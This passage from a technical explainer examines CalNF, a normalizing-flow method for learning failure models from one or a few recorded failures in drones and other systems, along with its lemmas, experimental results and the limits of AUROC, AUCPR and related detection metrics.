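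The one-variable example shows how much this can matter. Readings have a mean of 0 in normal operation and 3 in the known failure, with a standard deviation of about 1.12 from posterior uncertainty and noise together. If we accept false alarms on 5 percent of normal readings, the ratio test raises an alarm above 1.84 and catches 85 percent of the failures. The nominal model alone raises an alarm below −2.19 or above 2.19 and catches 77 percent, because half of its false alarms come from low readings, on the opposite side from the failure. The failure model alone raises an alarm between about 1.84 and 4.16 and catches only 70 percent. It misses the strongest cases, such as the reading of 6 in the table, which scores the same as a normal reading.

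In the drone model, the failure score also can't distinguish a stuck elevator from calm flight. In a simplified version of the model, the pitch rate equals K times the gap between commanded and measured pitch, plus noise of 1 degree per second. K is 1 per second for a healthy plane and 0 for a plane with a stuck elevator. In calm, level flight the gap is zero, so the healthy and failure models both correctly predict no rotation and give a score of −0.92. If the elevator is stuck and the command is 10 degrees above the measured pitch, the plane still doesn't rotate, so the failure model again gives −0.92. The healthy model predicts 10 degrees per second and gives −50.92, so the difference between the two scores is 50, compared with 0 in calm flight.

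Uncertainty about K makes the failure score worse still. If the failure posterior for K has a standard deviation of 0.1, the score drops by 0.5 when the gap is 10 degrees and stays the same when the gap is zero. The real failure then ranks below calm flight, even though the failure model's average prediction is exactly right in both cases.

CalNF's flow already contains both posteriors, so an engineer could subtract the nominal ELBO from the failure ELBO. Both are bounds on the same log-likelihood, which cancels and leaves the difference between their gaps. This difference shows which posterior is closer to the causes that the new observation suggests on its own. In the one-variable example, it ranks readings in the same order as the true likelihood ratio. In general the order can differ, because the ELBO averages log-densities over z, while the likelihood ratio uses the logarithm of an average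 density.

The lemma's guarantee also has conditions that a real detector rarely meets. Both distributions must be known exactly, but an engineer with one failed flight has only a rough estimate of the failure distribution. The lemma also assumes a fixed set of readings. Abraham Wald developed a sequential version of the ratio test for cases where more readings can be taken before deciding.

Most importantly, the failures must come from the failure distribution used in the ratio. Suppose a new type of failure produces readings around −6, with the same spread as the others. At the thresholds above, the nominal model would catch more than 99.9 percent of these failures, while the ratio and the failure model would catch almost none. An engineer who expects both old and new types could run a nominal alarm alongside the ratio test, but the two together would have to stay within the same limit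 on false alarms.

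## How can a flow learn from one or a few failures?

In the drone benchmark, Dawson and colleagues had to learn CalNF's failure posterior from a single failed flight with 58 readings. A flow has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can overfit, matching those readings so closely that it predicts the next failure badly.

Other kinds of models have the same problem. *GAFT* (2026) describes a method for identifying hazards to ground robots, such as logs and roots that could trap them. A classifier trained on only a few recorded accidents can learn the texture, lighting or background of those scenes instead of the physical structures that caused the accidents.

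### Why a flexible model memorises its data

If we could observe the causes directly, the training data would be N values of z. The likelihood depends only on the density a model puts on those values, so probability placed elsewhere does not raise it. With no limit on its flexibility, the best-fitting model would put an infinitely narrow spike on each value.

In their Lemma 1, Dawson and colleagues add the limit that the density can't change by more than L per unit of distance. If the data points are far enough apart, the best-fitting model is a tent over each of the N points, with sides of slope L and 1/N of the probability inside. With four points on a line and L = 100, each tent is 5 high and reaches 0.05 to either side. A new failure of the same type that falls between the tents gets a density of zero. A real flow gives every point some density, but it can still give such a failure a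 very low score.

The lemma also gives the change in the model when we replace one data point with another a distance d away. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as sand and measures how far the sand has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its versions include W₁, the average distance the sand moves, and W₂, the square root of the average squared distance.

The lemma gives W₂ = d/N, which is the right value for W₁, since 1/N of the probability mass moves a distance d and the rest stays put. For W₂, the same move gives d/√N. With four points and d = 2, W₁ is 0.5 and W₂ is 1. W₂ can be smaller if other data points lie in between, because several portions of the mass can then each move a short distance, but it is never less than d/N.

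The lemma's main conclusion still holds after this correction. With a single data point, the model moves the full distance d, and each point matters less as the dataset grows. But a point's influence may shrink more slowly than the lemma implies. With a hundred times as many points, W₂ may fall by a factor of only 10, not 100.

In the drone problem, nobody observes the causes, so there are no known values of z for the probability density to peak at. Dawson and colleagues state in a footnote, without proof, that similar results hold when a model maximizes the ELBO. Overfitting in the drone problem would mean treating the gusts and sensor noise of one flight as part of how the damaged plane responds to its controls.

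### Averaging several models

A common remedy for overfitting is to train several models and average them. In bootstrapping, each model trains on its own resample, made by drawing N points at random with replacement from the N in the dataset. If the dataset has four points, a resample contains all four only 9 percent of the time, and 2.7 different points on average. Because most models miss some points, we might hope the average depends less on any one point.

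By Lemma 2, averaging models trained on resamples doesn't work in the setting of Lemma 1. As the number of models grows, their average approaches a single model trained on all the data. Each point appears once per resample on average, so each tent still gets 1/N of the probability.

The proof contains a small error. It treats a point drawn twice as two stacked tents, which would be twice as steep as the limit L allows. In one dimension, the best tent for such a point is about 1.4 times as tall and 1.4 times as wide as usual. The average is therefore not exactly the single model's density, but it still puts all its probability near the same N points.

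More importantly, the lemma may not describe real ensembles. It assumes infinitely many models, each fitted perfectly, but real neural networks start from random weights and end up with different fits even on identical data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports experiments in which this training randomness contributed more to an ensemble's uncertainty than the sampling of the data did. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) recommends training every network on the full dataset and relying on the random starting weights to make them differ. Resampling can make networks worse because a resample of a large dataset contains only about 63 percent of its points.

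*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) shows that, in a linear model, an ensemble can match the true posterior if it combines bootstrapping with prior functions, random functions added to each member's output. Lemma 2 is therefore a reason to distrust plain bootstrapping on very small datasets, but it doesn't rule out ensembles in general.

### Pulling the model towards normal operation

Another remedy is to learn the nominal posterior first and use it to restrain the failure posterior. The flow then maximizes

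ELBO on the failure data − β × KL(nominal posterior ‖ failure posterior).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The flow can still memorise the failure data if β is too small, and the failure posterior becomes a copy of the nominal one if β is too large.

We can see the difficulty in the earlier example with one hidden cause, where a reading x equals z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The nominal posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Suppose we have one failure, with a reading of 3, and fit only the mean m of the failure posterior, keeping its standard deviation at 0.5. If we ignore the prior, the ELBO loses ½(3 − m)² and the penalty takes away another 2βm². The best compromise is

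m = 3 / (1 + 4β).

This gives 2.88 for β = 0.01, 2.14 for β = 0.1 and 0.60 for β = 1. The best choice is β = 0 if the true cause was 3, or β = 0.125 if it was 2 and noise added the rest, but we can't tell from a single reading which is right.

With more failures, an engineer could hold some back, try several values of β and keep the one that best predicts the held-back failures. If only one flight has failed, the engineer can hold back only other readings from that flight.

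*Learning Informative Prior with Infinite-Dimensional Continuous Normalizing Flow for Bayesian Inverse Problem* (2026) trains flows on examples of an unknown quantity, or on noisy measurements of such examples, then uses the flows as priors when inferring a new case. In a simple test, the estimate from the original, untrained prior had a relatively large error. This approach is harder to apply to failures, because their causes may lie far from anything in the nominal data.

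### How CalNF trains its flow

CalNF also resamples the failure data, but it trains one flow on all the resamples instead of a separate model on each. It has no explicit penalty for moving away from the nominal posterior.

In the drone problem, the program draws 58 readings with replacement from the failed flight, and does this K = 5 times. Each resample contains about 37 different readings. The program then gives the resamples one-hot labels, with (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the second, and so on. The 2,235 nominal readings get the zero label, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

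Because the flow is conditional on the label, one set of weights can produce a nominal posterior and five candidate failure posteriors, q₁ to q₅. To train the weights, the program reduces the loss

−(1/K) Σᵢ ELBO(resample i; label i) − ELBO(nominal data; zero label) − ELBO(all failure data; c) + β Σᵢ≠ⱼ KL(qᵢ ‖ qⱼ).

The ELBO terms train the flow to assign high likelihood to each resample of the failure data, the complete failure data and the nominal data. Each ELBO is an average over its own readings, so the nominal data don't outweigh the failure data despite being far more numerous. The failure data count twice as much as the nominal data because they appear both as resamples and as the complete set.

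The KL term penalizes differences between the candidates. All five resamples come from the same flight, so a large difference between their posteriors is probably due to chance in the resampling. β again sets the strength of the penalty, but this penalty pulls the candidates towards one another rather than towards normal operation.

The remaining symbol, c, is a sixth label, for the complete failure data. It starts at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), midway between the five candidates. The program adjusts c to raise the ELBO on all the failure data and ends with the calibrated label, c*. The detector uses the posterior q(z; c*). Dawson and colleagues first describe this search as a separate step with the flow's weights frozen, but their algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating c.

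An ordinary ensemble averages the candidates' densities. If one candidate peaks at 2 and another at 4, the average has two peaks. CalNF instead searches for a single label whose posterior fits all the failures, and that posterior could have one peak at 3.

A search over five numbers should have much less room to overfit than a search over thousands of weights. However, the full set of failures affects the result through more than the label search, because the term for the complete failure data also changes the weights. The resamples and the nominal data therefore have to keep the weights from memorising those failures.

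### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Dawson and colleagues argue that sharing one flow also restrains the failure posterior implicitly. The label affects which cause z the flow produces from a random number u. Suppose that changing the label by a given distance never moves z by more than L times that distance. (This L limits the flow's response to the label, whereas the L in Lemma 1 limited the slope of the density.) Theorem 1 then states that

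W₂(nominal posterior, failure posterior) ≤ L‖c*‖.

Here ‖c*‖ is the length of the calibrated label, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

To prove this, suppose we run a random u through the flow twice, once with the zero label and once with c*. The labels are ‖c*‖ apart, so the resulting causes are at most L‖c*‖ apart. Pairing the causes this way for every u turns the nominal posterior into the failure posterior without moving any point further than L‖c*‖. The Wasserstein distance measures the movement under the most efficient pairing, so it can't be larger than L‖c*‖.

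If c* stays at its starting value, its length is about 0.45, so with L = 10 the two posteriors are at most 4.5 apart. A calibrated label closer to zero would lower this limit.

The theorem is correct, but its usefulness in practice depends on L, and the loss has no term that keeps L small. For spline flows, Dawson and colleagues put L at no more than twice the steepest slope between neighbouring points of the spline. That slope describes how the output changes with u, but the theorem requires a bound on how the output changes with the label, which also depends on the network that turns the label into a spline. Their bound on L therefore doesn't establish that the theorem's limit is tight enough to matter in the experiments.

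A small distance between the posteriors isn't always desirable either. The theorem limits how far the failure posterior can move from normal operation, even if the real failure is further away, but it doesn't limit the error in the failure posterior.

### Results on held-out failures

Dawson and colleagues tested CalNF on four problems, measuring how well the failure posterior explained failures outside the training data. In the simplest problem, nominal points lie along one crescent in a plane and failure points lie along another. The seismic problem is to infer ground density from waves recorded at nine receivers, and its "failures" are a second kind of ground profile. The other two use real data from drone flights and from days of Southwest Airlines traffic at four airports.

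| Problem | Hidden variables | Nominal training data | Failure training data | Failure test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D crescents | 2 | 1,000 points | 20 points | new synthetic points |
| Seismic | 100 | 100 samples | 4 samples | 500 synthetic samples |
| Drone | 21 | 2,235 readings from 10 flights | 58 readings from 1 flight | 69 readings from 1 flight |
| Air traffic | 24 | 9 days | 4 days | 4 days |

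The next table gives the ELBO on the held-out failures, in nats (natural-logarithm units) per dimension. Higher values are better. Each entry is the mean over four random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ±. The seismic and air-traffic columns are scaled by 10⁻³. The Wasserstein row shows the best result for each problem from three penalty strengths.

| Method | Drone | Air traffic | 2D crescents | Seismic |
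|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 2.87 ± 1.42 | −2.26 ± 0.10 | −3.22 ± 0.13 | 44.7 ± 0.58 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 3.26 ± 1.54 | −2.23 ± 0.09 | −2.03 ± 0.04 | 44.7 ± 0.39 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 3.02 ± 1.19 | −2.23 ± 0.10 | −1.04 ± 0.06 | 44.3 ± 0.40 |
| Wasserstein penalty | −1.54 ± 4.31 | −5.80 ± 2.45 | −1.67 ± 0.05 | 36.7 ± 2.94 |
| Ensemble | 6.65 ± 0.98 | −2.23 ± 0.06 | −0.84 ± 0.14 | 46.1 ± 0.42 |
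| Ensemble without nominal data | −5.81 ± 3.41 | −2.07 ± 0.11 | −1.33 ± 0.23 | 45.9 ± 0.61 |
| CalNF | 7.55 ± 0.60 | −2.11 ± 0.13 | −0.90 ± 0.10 | 46.4 ± 0.26 |

CalNF did much better than the KL penalty on the drone and seismic problems. On the drone problem the difference is about 4.3, or five standard errors. But CalNF has the best mean on only two of the four problems, so the paper's claim that it beat the baselines on all of them is wrong. The ensemble has a better mean than CalNF on the 2D problem (−0.84 against −0.90), and the ensemble without nominal data has a better mean on air traffic (−2.07 against −2.11).

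Even there, its lead over the ordinary ensemble is uncertain. The lead on the drone problem is 0.90, or about 2.5 times the density per dimension, but that is only 1.6 standard errors with four seeds. The lead on the seismic problem is even smaller relative to the noise. Running new seeds also doesn't test how the methods would do on other flights, because the drone test uses only one.

The ensemble did better than a pessimistic reading of Lemma 2 would suggest. On the drone problem, it scored about twice as high as the best KL penalty. The random starting weights may explain some of this. The nominal data may also have helped, since the ensemble did far worse without that data.

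The KL rows also provide evidence on whether β is hard to choose. On the 2D problem, the choice matters a great deal. The largest of the three values tested did best there, so an even larger β might have matched CalNF. On the other three problems, all three values gave almost the same result, so a poor choice of β within this range doesn't explain why the KL penalty did worse than CalNF on the drone problem.

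The baseline with the Wasserstein penalty did worst on most of the problems, but some of its poor performance may come from the type of flow rather than the penalty. It uses a continuous flow, which transforms u gradually by following a differential equation, while CalNF uses splines.

In the seismic example that Dawson and colleagues show, CalNF recovers the shape of the underground layer and the other methods don't. The ensemble's ELBO is only slightly lower than CalNF's on this problem, so a small difference in ELBO can go with a large difference in the inferred causes.

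Lemma 1 applies most closely to the image experiments, where no variables are hidden. The nominal data were all the training images of one class, and the "failures" were 64 images of another. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a single flow had an average negative log-likelihood of 148.6 bits per dimension on held-out images, compared with 85.9 for the ensemble and 23.3 for CalNF. Lower is better for a negative log-likelihood, although the table's caption states the reverse, so CalNF clearly did best. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CalNF was only slightly better, with −5.99 against −5.77 for both alternatives.

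### Which parts of CalNF matter

To find out what each part contributes, Dawson and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured the held-out ELBO again.

| Version | 2D crescents | Seismic | Drone | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CalNF | −0.90 ± 0.1 | 46.3 ± 0.2 | 6.95 ± 1.2 | −2.01 ± 0.1 |
| Fixed label c | −0.96 ± 0.2 | 46.2 ± 0.4 | 7.86 ± 1.0 | −2.02 ± 0.1 |
| No nominal data | −1.12 ± 0.2 | 46.1 ± 0.4 | −9.22 ± 10 | −2.03 ± 0.2 |
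| No resampling | −1.03 ± 0.2 | 43.9 ± 2.8 | −3.65 ± 11 | −2.05 ± 0.1 |

On the drone problem, removing either the nominal data or the resampling ruins performance. The results also varied enormously between seeds, with standard deviations of 10 and 11. An engineer with only one failed flight would have no second one to check whether training had gone well.

It makes physical sense that the nominal data help. A stuck elevator doesn't affect the ailerons, so many of the 21 hidden variables should be about the same as in normal flight, and ten normal flights provide far more information about them than 58 readings. In MIT's account, Dawson explains that the model learned "what is feasible, what is possible" from data on typical operations.

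The calibrated label did not help on the drone problem. Searching for c* gave 6.95 and fixing c gave 7.86, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. On the seismic problem, the search improved the result slightly at every number of resamples tested. These results give little reason to think the search matters much. Dawson and colleagues present it as one of the main differences between CalNF and an ordinary ensemble, but they attribute most of the improvement to resampling.

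For air traffic, no part made a measurable difference. There were only nine nominal days to learn from, and the ensemble did better without them.

The full version of CalNF also scored differently here than in the main comparison, with a mean of 6.95 instead of 7.55 on the drone problem and −2.01 instead of −2.11 on air traffic. These shifts are nearly as large as some of its leads over the ensemble, which is another reason to give those leads little weight.

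### How few failures are enough, and what training costs

Dawson and colleagues varied the number of failures on the 2D problem while keeping 1,000 nominal points. With at least 100 failures, or 10 percent of the nominal data, the held-out ELBO was high and did not improve with more failures. Performance began to deteriorate between 20 and 50 failures (2 to 5 percent) and dropped sharply with fewer than 20.

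These percentages are not a general rule, because the experiment kept the number of nominal points fixed and so can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of the number of failures. The drone's 58 failure readings amount to 2.6 percent of its nominal data, but they come from one flight, so they probably contain less information than 58 independent points would.

The same experiment shows that β still matters in CalNF. A larger β gave better results when failures were very scarce, because it kept the candidates from diverging because of noise. A smaller β was better when failures were plentiful. Dawson and colleagues describe the method as "hyperparameter-insensitive" and used β = 1.0 and K = 5 on all four main problems, but an engineer would still have to choose β without knowing exactly how informative the failures are. Increasing K slightly improved results on the seismic problem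 but required more computation.

CalNF takes longer to train than the penalty methods because each training step evaluates the model on every resample and once more for the calibrated label. The table shows average training times in minutes.

| Method | 2D crescents | Seismic | Drone | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 31 | 84 |
| Ensemble | 1.6 | 14 | 76 | 148 |
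| CalNF | 2.4 | 20 | 78 | 174 |

Dawson and colleagues write that training takes no more than two hours on these problems, but air traffic took nearly three. They estimate that renting computers for the entire project, including preliminary experiments, would cost less than $200. The members of an ensemble can train in parallel on separate computers, which is harder to arrange for CalNF's single flow. Once trained, CalNF takes no longer to run than an ordinary flow of the same kind.

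### When failures have little in common with normal operation

CalNF assumes that failures share some structure with normal operation. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the shared flow may not help if failures come from a radically different distribution. A stuck elevator fits the assumption well, since the rest of the plane still works. A plane that has lost part of a wing might respond differently to every command, in which case data from its normal flights would be little help in predicting its behaviour. The recorded failures alone aren't always enough to tell which case applies.

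An alternative is to create more data around the failure. *Fail2Progress* (2025), a method for robots, assumes that large neural networks typically can't learn from a single failure. It searches for simulated scenes that match what the robot's sensors recorded before the failure, then repeats the failed skill in those scenes with various actions. The search favours scenes and actions that should give the model the most information about the failure. This requires a good simulator, and simulated failures would still differ from real ones in the ways described earlier.

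Failures of similar machines can also help. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) trains a common model on one group of machines and adapts it to each new machine. The common model detected 61 percent of failures on machines it had not been trained on. Adaptation raised this to 91.5 percent and nearly halved false alerts. The test used simulated refrigerators, so the figures may not carry over to real equipment.

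CalNF also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. It learns what the known failures have in common, and a handful of them gives little information about how often failures occur. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) addresses that problem with a method called FAMIS, which, like CalNF, passes several components through one shared flow. The paper cites CalNF as an earlier use of flows for rare events. CalNF penalizes differences between its candidates because its resamples all describe the same few failures. FAMIS has to find separate kinds of failure that nobody has recorded, so it rewards its components for being different.

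FAMIS doesn't need failure data, but it needs a function that determines whether a given set of conditions leads to failure. It tries many conditions, concentrates on those close to failure, and corrects for oversampling them. Helal and Elvira designed it for failure probabilities that are typically between one in ten thousand and one in a billion. An engineer can use such a method with a reliable simulator, but not with only the telemetry of a crashed drone.

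## What do AUROC and AUCPR measure, and what do they miss?

The ELBO on held-out failures shows how well a model explains new failures, but an alarm also has to separate failures from normal operation. Researchers usually measure this separation with AUROC or AUCPR, two numbers between 0 and 1 that depend only on how the scores rank the test observations. Researchers can therefore compare scores on different scales, such as an ELBO and a classifier's output, without first choosing a threshold.

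### From a threshold to an area

Suppose we choose a threshold and raise an alarm for every observation that scores above it. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of failure observations that trigger an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of normal observations that trigger an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that come from real failures.

Lowering the threshold triggers more alarms, both true and false. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls, and AUROC is the area under it. This area is the probability that a random failure observation scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. AUCPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

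Take ten observations, two from failures (F) and eight from normal operation (N), ranked from most to least suspicious:

F N F N N N N N N N

The two failures and eight normal observations form 16 pairs. The first failure ranks above all eight normal observations and the second above seven, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. We can estimate AUCPR with average precision, the mean of the precision at each failure. At the first failure, the only alarm so far is correct, so precision is 1. At the second, two of three alarms are correct, so precision is 2/3. The average is 0.83.

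Now replace each normal observation with ten similar ones, so that ten normal observations separate the two failures and 70 follow.

| Test set | AUROC | Average precision | Average precision of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 failures, 8 normal | 0.94 | 0.83 | about 0.20 |
| 2 failures, 80 normal | 0.94 | 0.58 | about 0.02 |

AUROC stays the same because the second failure still ranks above seven-eighths of the normal observations. Average precision falls because catching that failure now produces ten false alarms instead of one. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the share of failures in the test set, but its AUCPR roughly equals that share.

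AUCPR also depends on how a program joins the points of the curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that joining them with straight lines can badly overstate the area. In their most extreme example, this gives an area of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031. Average precision avoids the problem because it doesn't draw lines between points.

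### Which area to prefer when failures are rare

Davis and Goadrich argued that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's on a given test set, its precision-recall curve is never below the other's either. AUROC and AUCPR can therefore rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross.

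They give an example with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUCPR of 0.514, while another has 0.875 and 0.038. The first places more than half of the positives near the top and the rest much lower. If these were failure detectors, the first would catch half the failures with few false alarms, while the second would catch almost none without many false alarms, despite its higher AUROC.

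Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found a similar reversal in real data. They compared programs that search for a type of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The program with the best AUROC (0.886) had an AUCPR of only 0.054, while another with an AUROC of 0.772 had an AUCPR of 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that precision-recall plots are better for imbalanced data.

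McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject imbalance as the reason for choosing AUCPR. They write the two areas in a form that makes the difference clear. If t is the score of a random failure observation, then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUCPR = 1 − P(normal) × E[FPR(t) / P(alarm at t)],

where FPR(t) is the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and P(alarm at t) is the share of all observations that would trigger an alarm there. Dividing by this share gives false alarms more weight near the top of the ranking, where alarms are rare.

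A second ranking shows the effect:

N F N N F N N N N N

Its AUROC is 0.75 and its average precision is 0.45. Each failure ranks just below a normal observation, and we can correct either mistake by swapping the failure with the observation above it. Either swap alone raises AUROC to 0.81. But moving the upper failure raises average precision to 0.70, while moving the lower one raises it only to 0.50.

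Correcting a higher mistake doesn't always raise AUCPR more, although McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. In the ranking N N N N F F N F, correcting the lower mistake raises average precision slightly more than correcting the upper one. The theorem's claim holds for average precision whenever precision is no higher at the lower failure than at the upper one, which is common when failures are rare.

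They therefore recommend AUCPR when false alarms are the worse error, and AUROC when missed positives are worse, as in early cancer screening. They also warn that AUCPR can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. For a mixed fleet, this could mean choosing a detector that does better on the least reliable aircraft and worse on the others. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUCPR better for imbalanced data. Many of these cited Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the precision-recall curve but not the area under it.

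Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also defend AUROC. In their simulations, changing the share of positives left AUROC the same but changed AUCPR drastically. Dividing AUCPR by its chance level didn't remove this dependence. In the worked example above, the divided score is about 4 for the small test set and 24 for the large one, although the detector is equally good in both. AUCPRs from test sets with different shares of failures are therefore not comparable. For users who care mainly about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates up to a limit such as 10 percent.

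When a test set contains very few failures, a detector can get a high AUROC by luck. If there is a single failure observation and many normal ones, a random score is about equally likely to place the failure anywhere in the ranking. Half of random scores then have an AUROC above 0.5, and the average AUROC in that half is about 0.75. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) reports lucky results of about this size in simulations.

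*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested random scores on 250 recordings with one anomaly each. The best of 41 attempts came within 10 percent of the best real detector's AUROC on 60 percent of the recordings, but within 10 percent of its AUCPR on only 8 percent. With a single attempt, the figures were 4 and 2 percent. A researcher who tries many random seeds and reports the best one can therefore inflate AUROC much more easily than AUCPR. But when a detector is good, a small ranking change can affect AUCPR much more than AUROC. If a lone failure observation drops from first to second, its average precision halves while its AUROC hardly changes.

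McDermott and colleagues are right that class imbalance alone doesn't determine which metric suits failure alarms. But their advice to use AUROC when misses do serious harm assumes that users can set a low threshold and tolerate the false alarms. A screening clinic can follow up with a second test, but a drone's alarm runs throughout every flight, and operators will stop trusting it if it goes off every few minutes. Only the highest-ranked scores are then usable, which favours AUCPR or a partial AUROC limited to very low false-positive rates. Richardson and colleagues' limit of 10 percent would be far too high, since it allows 360 false alarms an hour at one score a second.

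### False alarms and delay

Neither AUROC nor AUCPR measures how many false alarms an operator would face. Suppose a detector produces one score a second and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In 1,000 flight hours it produces 3.6 million scores, and about 3,600 of them are false alarms.

The precision measured on a test set can hide this. Suppose the same detector catches 80 percent of failure seconds. On ALFA's two stuck-elevator flights, which have 181 seconds of normal flight and 23 seconds of failure, its expected precision is 99 percent. If the 1,000 hours in service include ten failures of 12 seconds each, the detector correctly flags 96 seconds and wrongly flags 3,600, for a precision of 2.6 percent. Its AUROC would still be high, at 0.997 if normal and failure scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

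A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better results at the threshold in use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, compares two models for a team that can review only some of its cases. When the team could review the fewest cases, the model with an AUROC of 0.770 caught fewer positive cases than the one with 0.747. Instead of relying on AUROC, an engineer could set an acceptable number of false alarms per flight hour and compare how many failures each detector catches within that limit.

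Waiting for two high scores in a row before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If scores from successive seconds were independent, this would reduce the 3,600 false alarms to about four. In practice a gust of wind can raise the score for several seconds, so the reduction would be smaller. Waiting also delays every correct alarm by at least a second.

Neither AUROC nor AUCPR measures how quickly a detector raises the alarm after a failure starts. Suppose a plane's elevator sticks for 12 seconds. One detector gives high scores in the first six seconds and low scores in the last six, and another does the reverse. Both rank the same number of failure observations above the normal ones, so their AUROCs and AUCPRs are identical. But the second detector raises the alarm six seconds later, which may be too late to recover the plane. Researchers therefore have to report the time from the start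 of the failure to the first alarm as well. They also need to report the false-alarm rate with it, because lowering a detector's threshold can make it react faster but can also cause more false alarms.

### Neighbouring readings and leaks

AUROC is a probability about randomly drawn observations, but telemetry arrives in sequences. *AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a detector for drone logs, uses windows of 9.6 seconds that start 0.8 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 92 percent of their readings.

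If researchers divide such windows at random between training and test sets, most test windows have near-copies in the training set. A model can then score well by recognising the weather, the aircraft or the route of a particular flight. Wei and colleagues avoid random splits for this reason. A test estimates performance on new flights only if all windows from each flight are in the same set.

Repeating a random split doesn't fix leakage. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain that the results may agree closely because every repetition contains the same leak. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the aim is to predict results for new people. Similarly, windows from the same flight count as only one case if the aim is to predict results for new flights.

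Information can also leak if researchers choose a model's settings using the same failures as in the final test, which will probably make the result too optimistic. But an engineer who has two failed flights and trains on one has only the other for both choosing settings and testing. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) tested many detectors on 40 tabular and six image datasets. They found that the number of known anomalies available for choosing settings was one of the main reasons why different experiments favoured different detectors.

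### Point adjustment and event scores

A single alarm during a failure may be enough to make operators look, so many researchers have used point adjustment. If the detector flags any moment of a failure, they count the entire failure as detected. They then usually calculate the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

Point adjustment can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a recording of 10,000 seconds contains one failure lasting 100 seconds, and a program flags 1 percent of seconds at random. It flags about one second of the failure and 99 seconds of normal operation, so its F1 score is about 0.01. But it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one second of the failure. If it does, point adjustment credits it with detecting all 100 seconds, and its F1 score rises to about 0.67. Longer failures make a lucky hit more likely and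 increase the credit for one. In a test on synthetic data, Lyu found that random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.89 at their best threshold.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a review of such measures, describes some stricter versions. One requires the detector to flag a minimum share of the failure, and another requires it to raise the alarm within the first few time steps. Both make lucky hits less likely, but their results depend on the share or the number of steps that researchers choose.

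Event scores count failures instead of seconds. Suppose a test set has one failure lasting 100 seconds and nine lasting 10 seconds each. Detector A flags all of the long failure and nothing else. Detector B flags the first two seconds of every failure. A's recall is 53 percent and B's is 11 percent when measured in seconds, but A catches only one of the ten failures and B catches all of them.

Wei and colleagues' results on real drone logs include such a reversal. In one test, a neural detector called CATCH had a higher AUROC than the much simpler Isolation Forest (0.74 against 0.69) but a lower event F1 (0.18 against 0.26). They chose each threshold using the test labels, so both F1 scores are probably higher than an engineer would achieve in practice.

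Event scores can reward alarms that last too long. Wei and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it overlaps a failure at all, so one alarm lasting an entire flight would match every failure in it. An event score therefore needs a limit on how much normal flying time the alarms may cover. How false alarms are grouped also matters. The 3,600 false alarms in the earlier example could be 3,600 separate interruptions or 60 alarms lasting a minute each, which an operator would experience very differently.

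### Uncertainty when only one flight has failed

Papers often report the mean and standard deviation of a result over several random seeds. A new seed changes how the model trains, but the test set stays the same. The standard deviation therefore measures how much the result varies with training, not how much it would vary if the test set contained different failures.

AUROC can vary little across random seeds but widely across failed flights. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of about 0.95 on half of all failed flights and 0.60 on the other half. If the test set contains one failed flight of the first kind, four seeds might give 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96. A paper would report 0.95 ± 0.01, although the average over many failed flights is about 0.78. More seeds would make the 0.95 look more certain without bringing it closer to 0.78. CalNF's drone test has this weakness because it includes only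 one failed flight.

Resampling by flight is a better way to estimate the uncertainty than resampling individual readings, which treats neighbouring readings as independent and so gives an interval that is too narrow. The program draws whole flights, with all their readings, from the test set with replacement and recalculates AUROC and AUCPR. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results for each metric gives its interval. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses this procedure with sequences of medical test results in place of flights.

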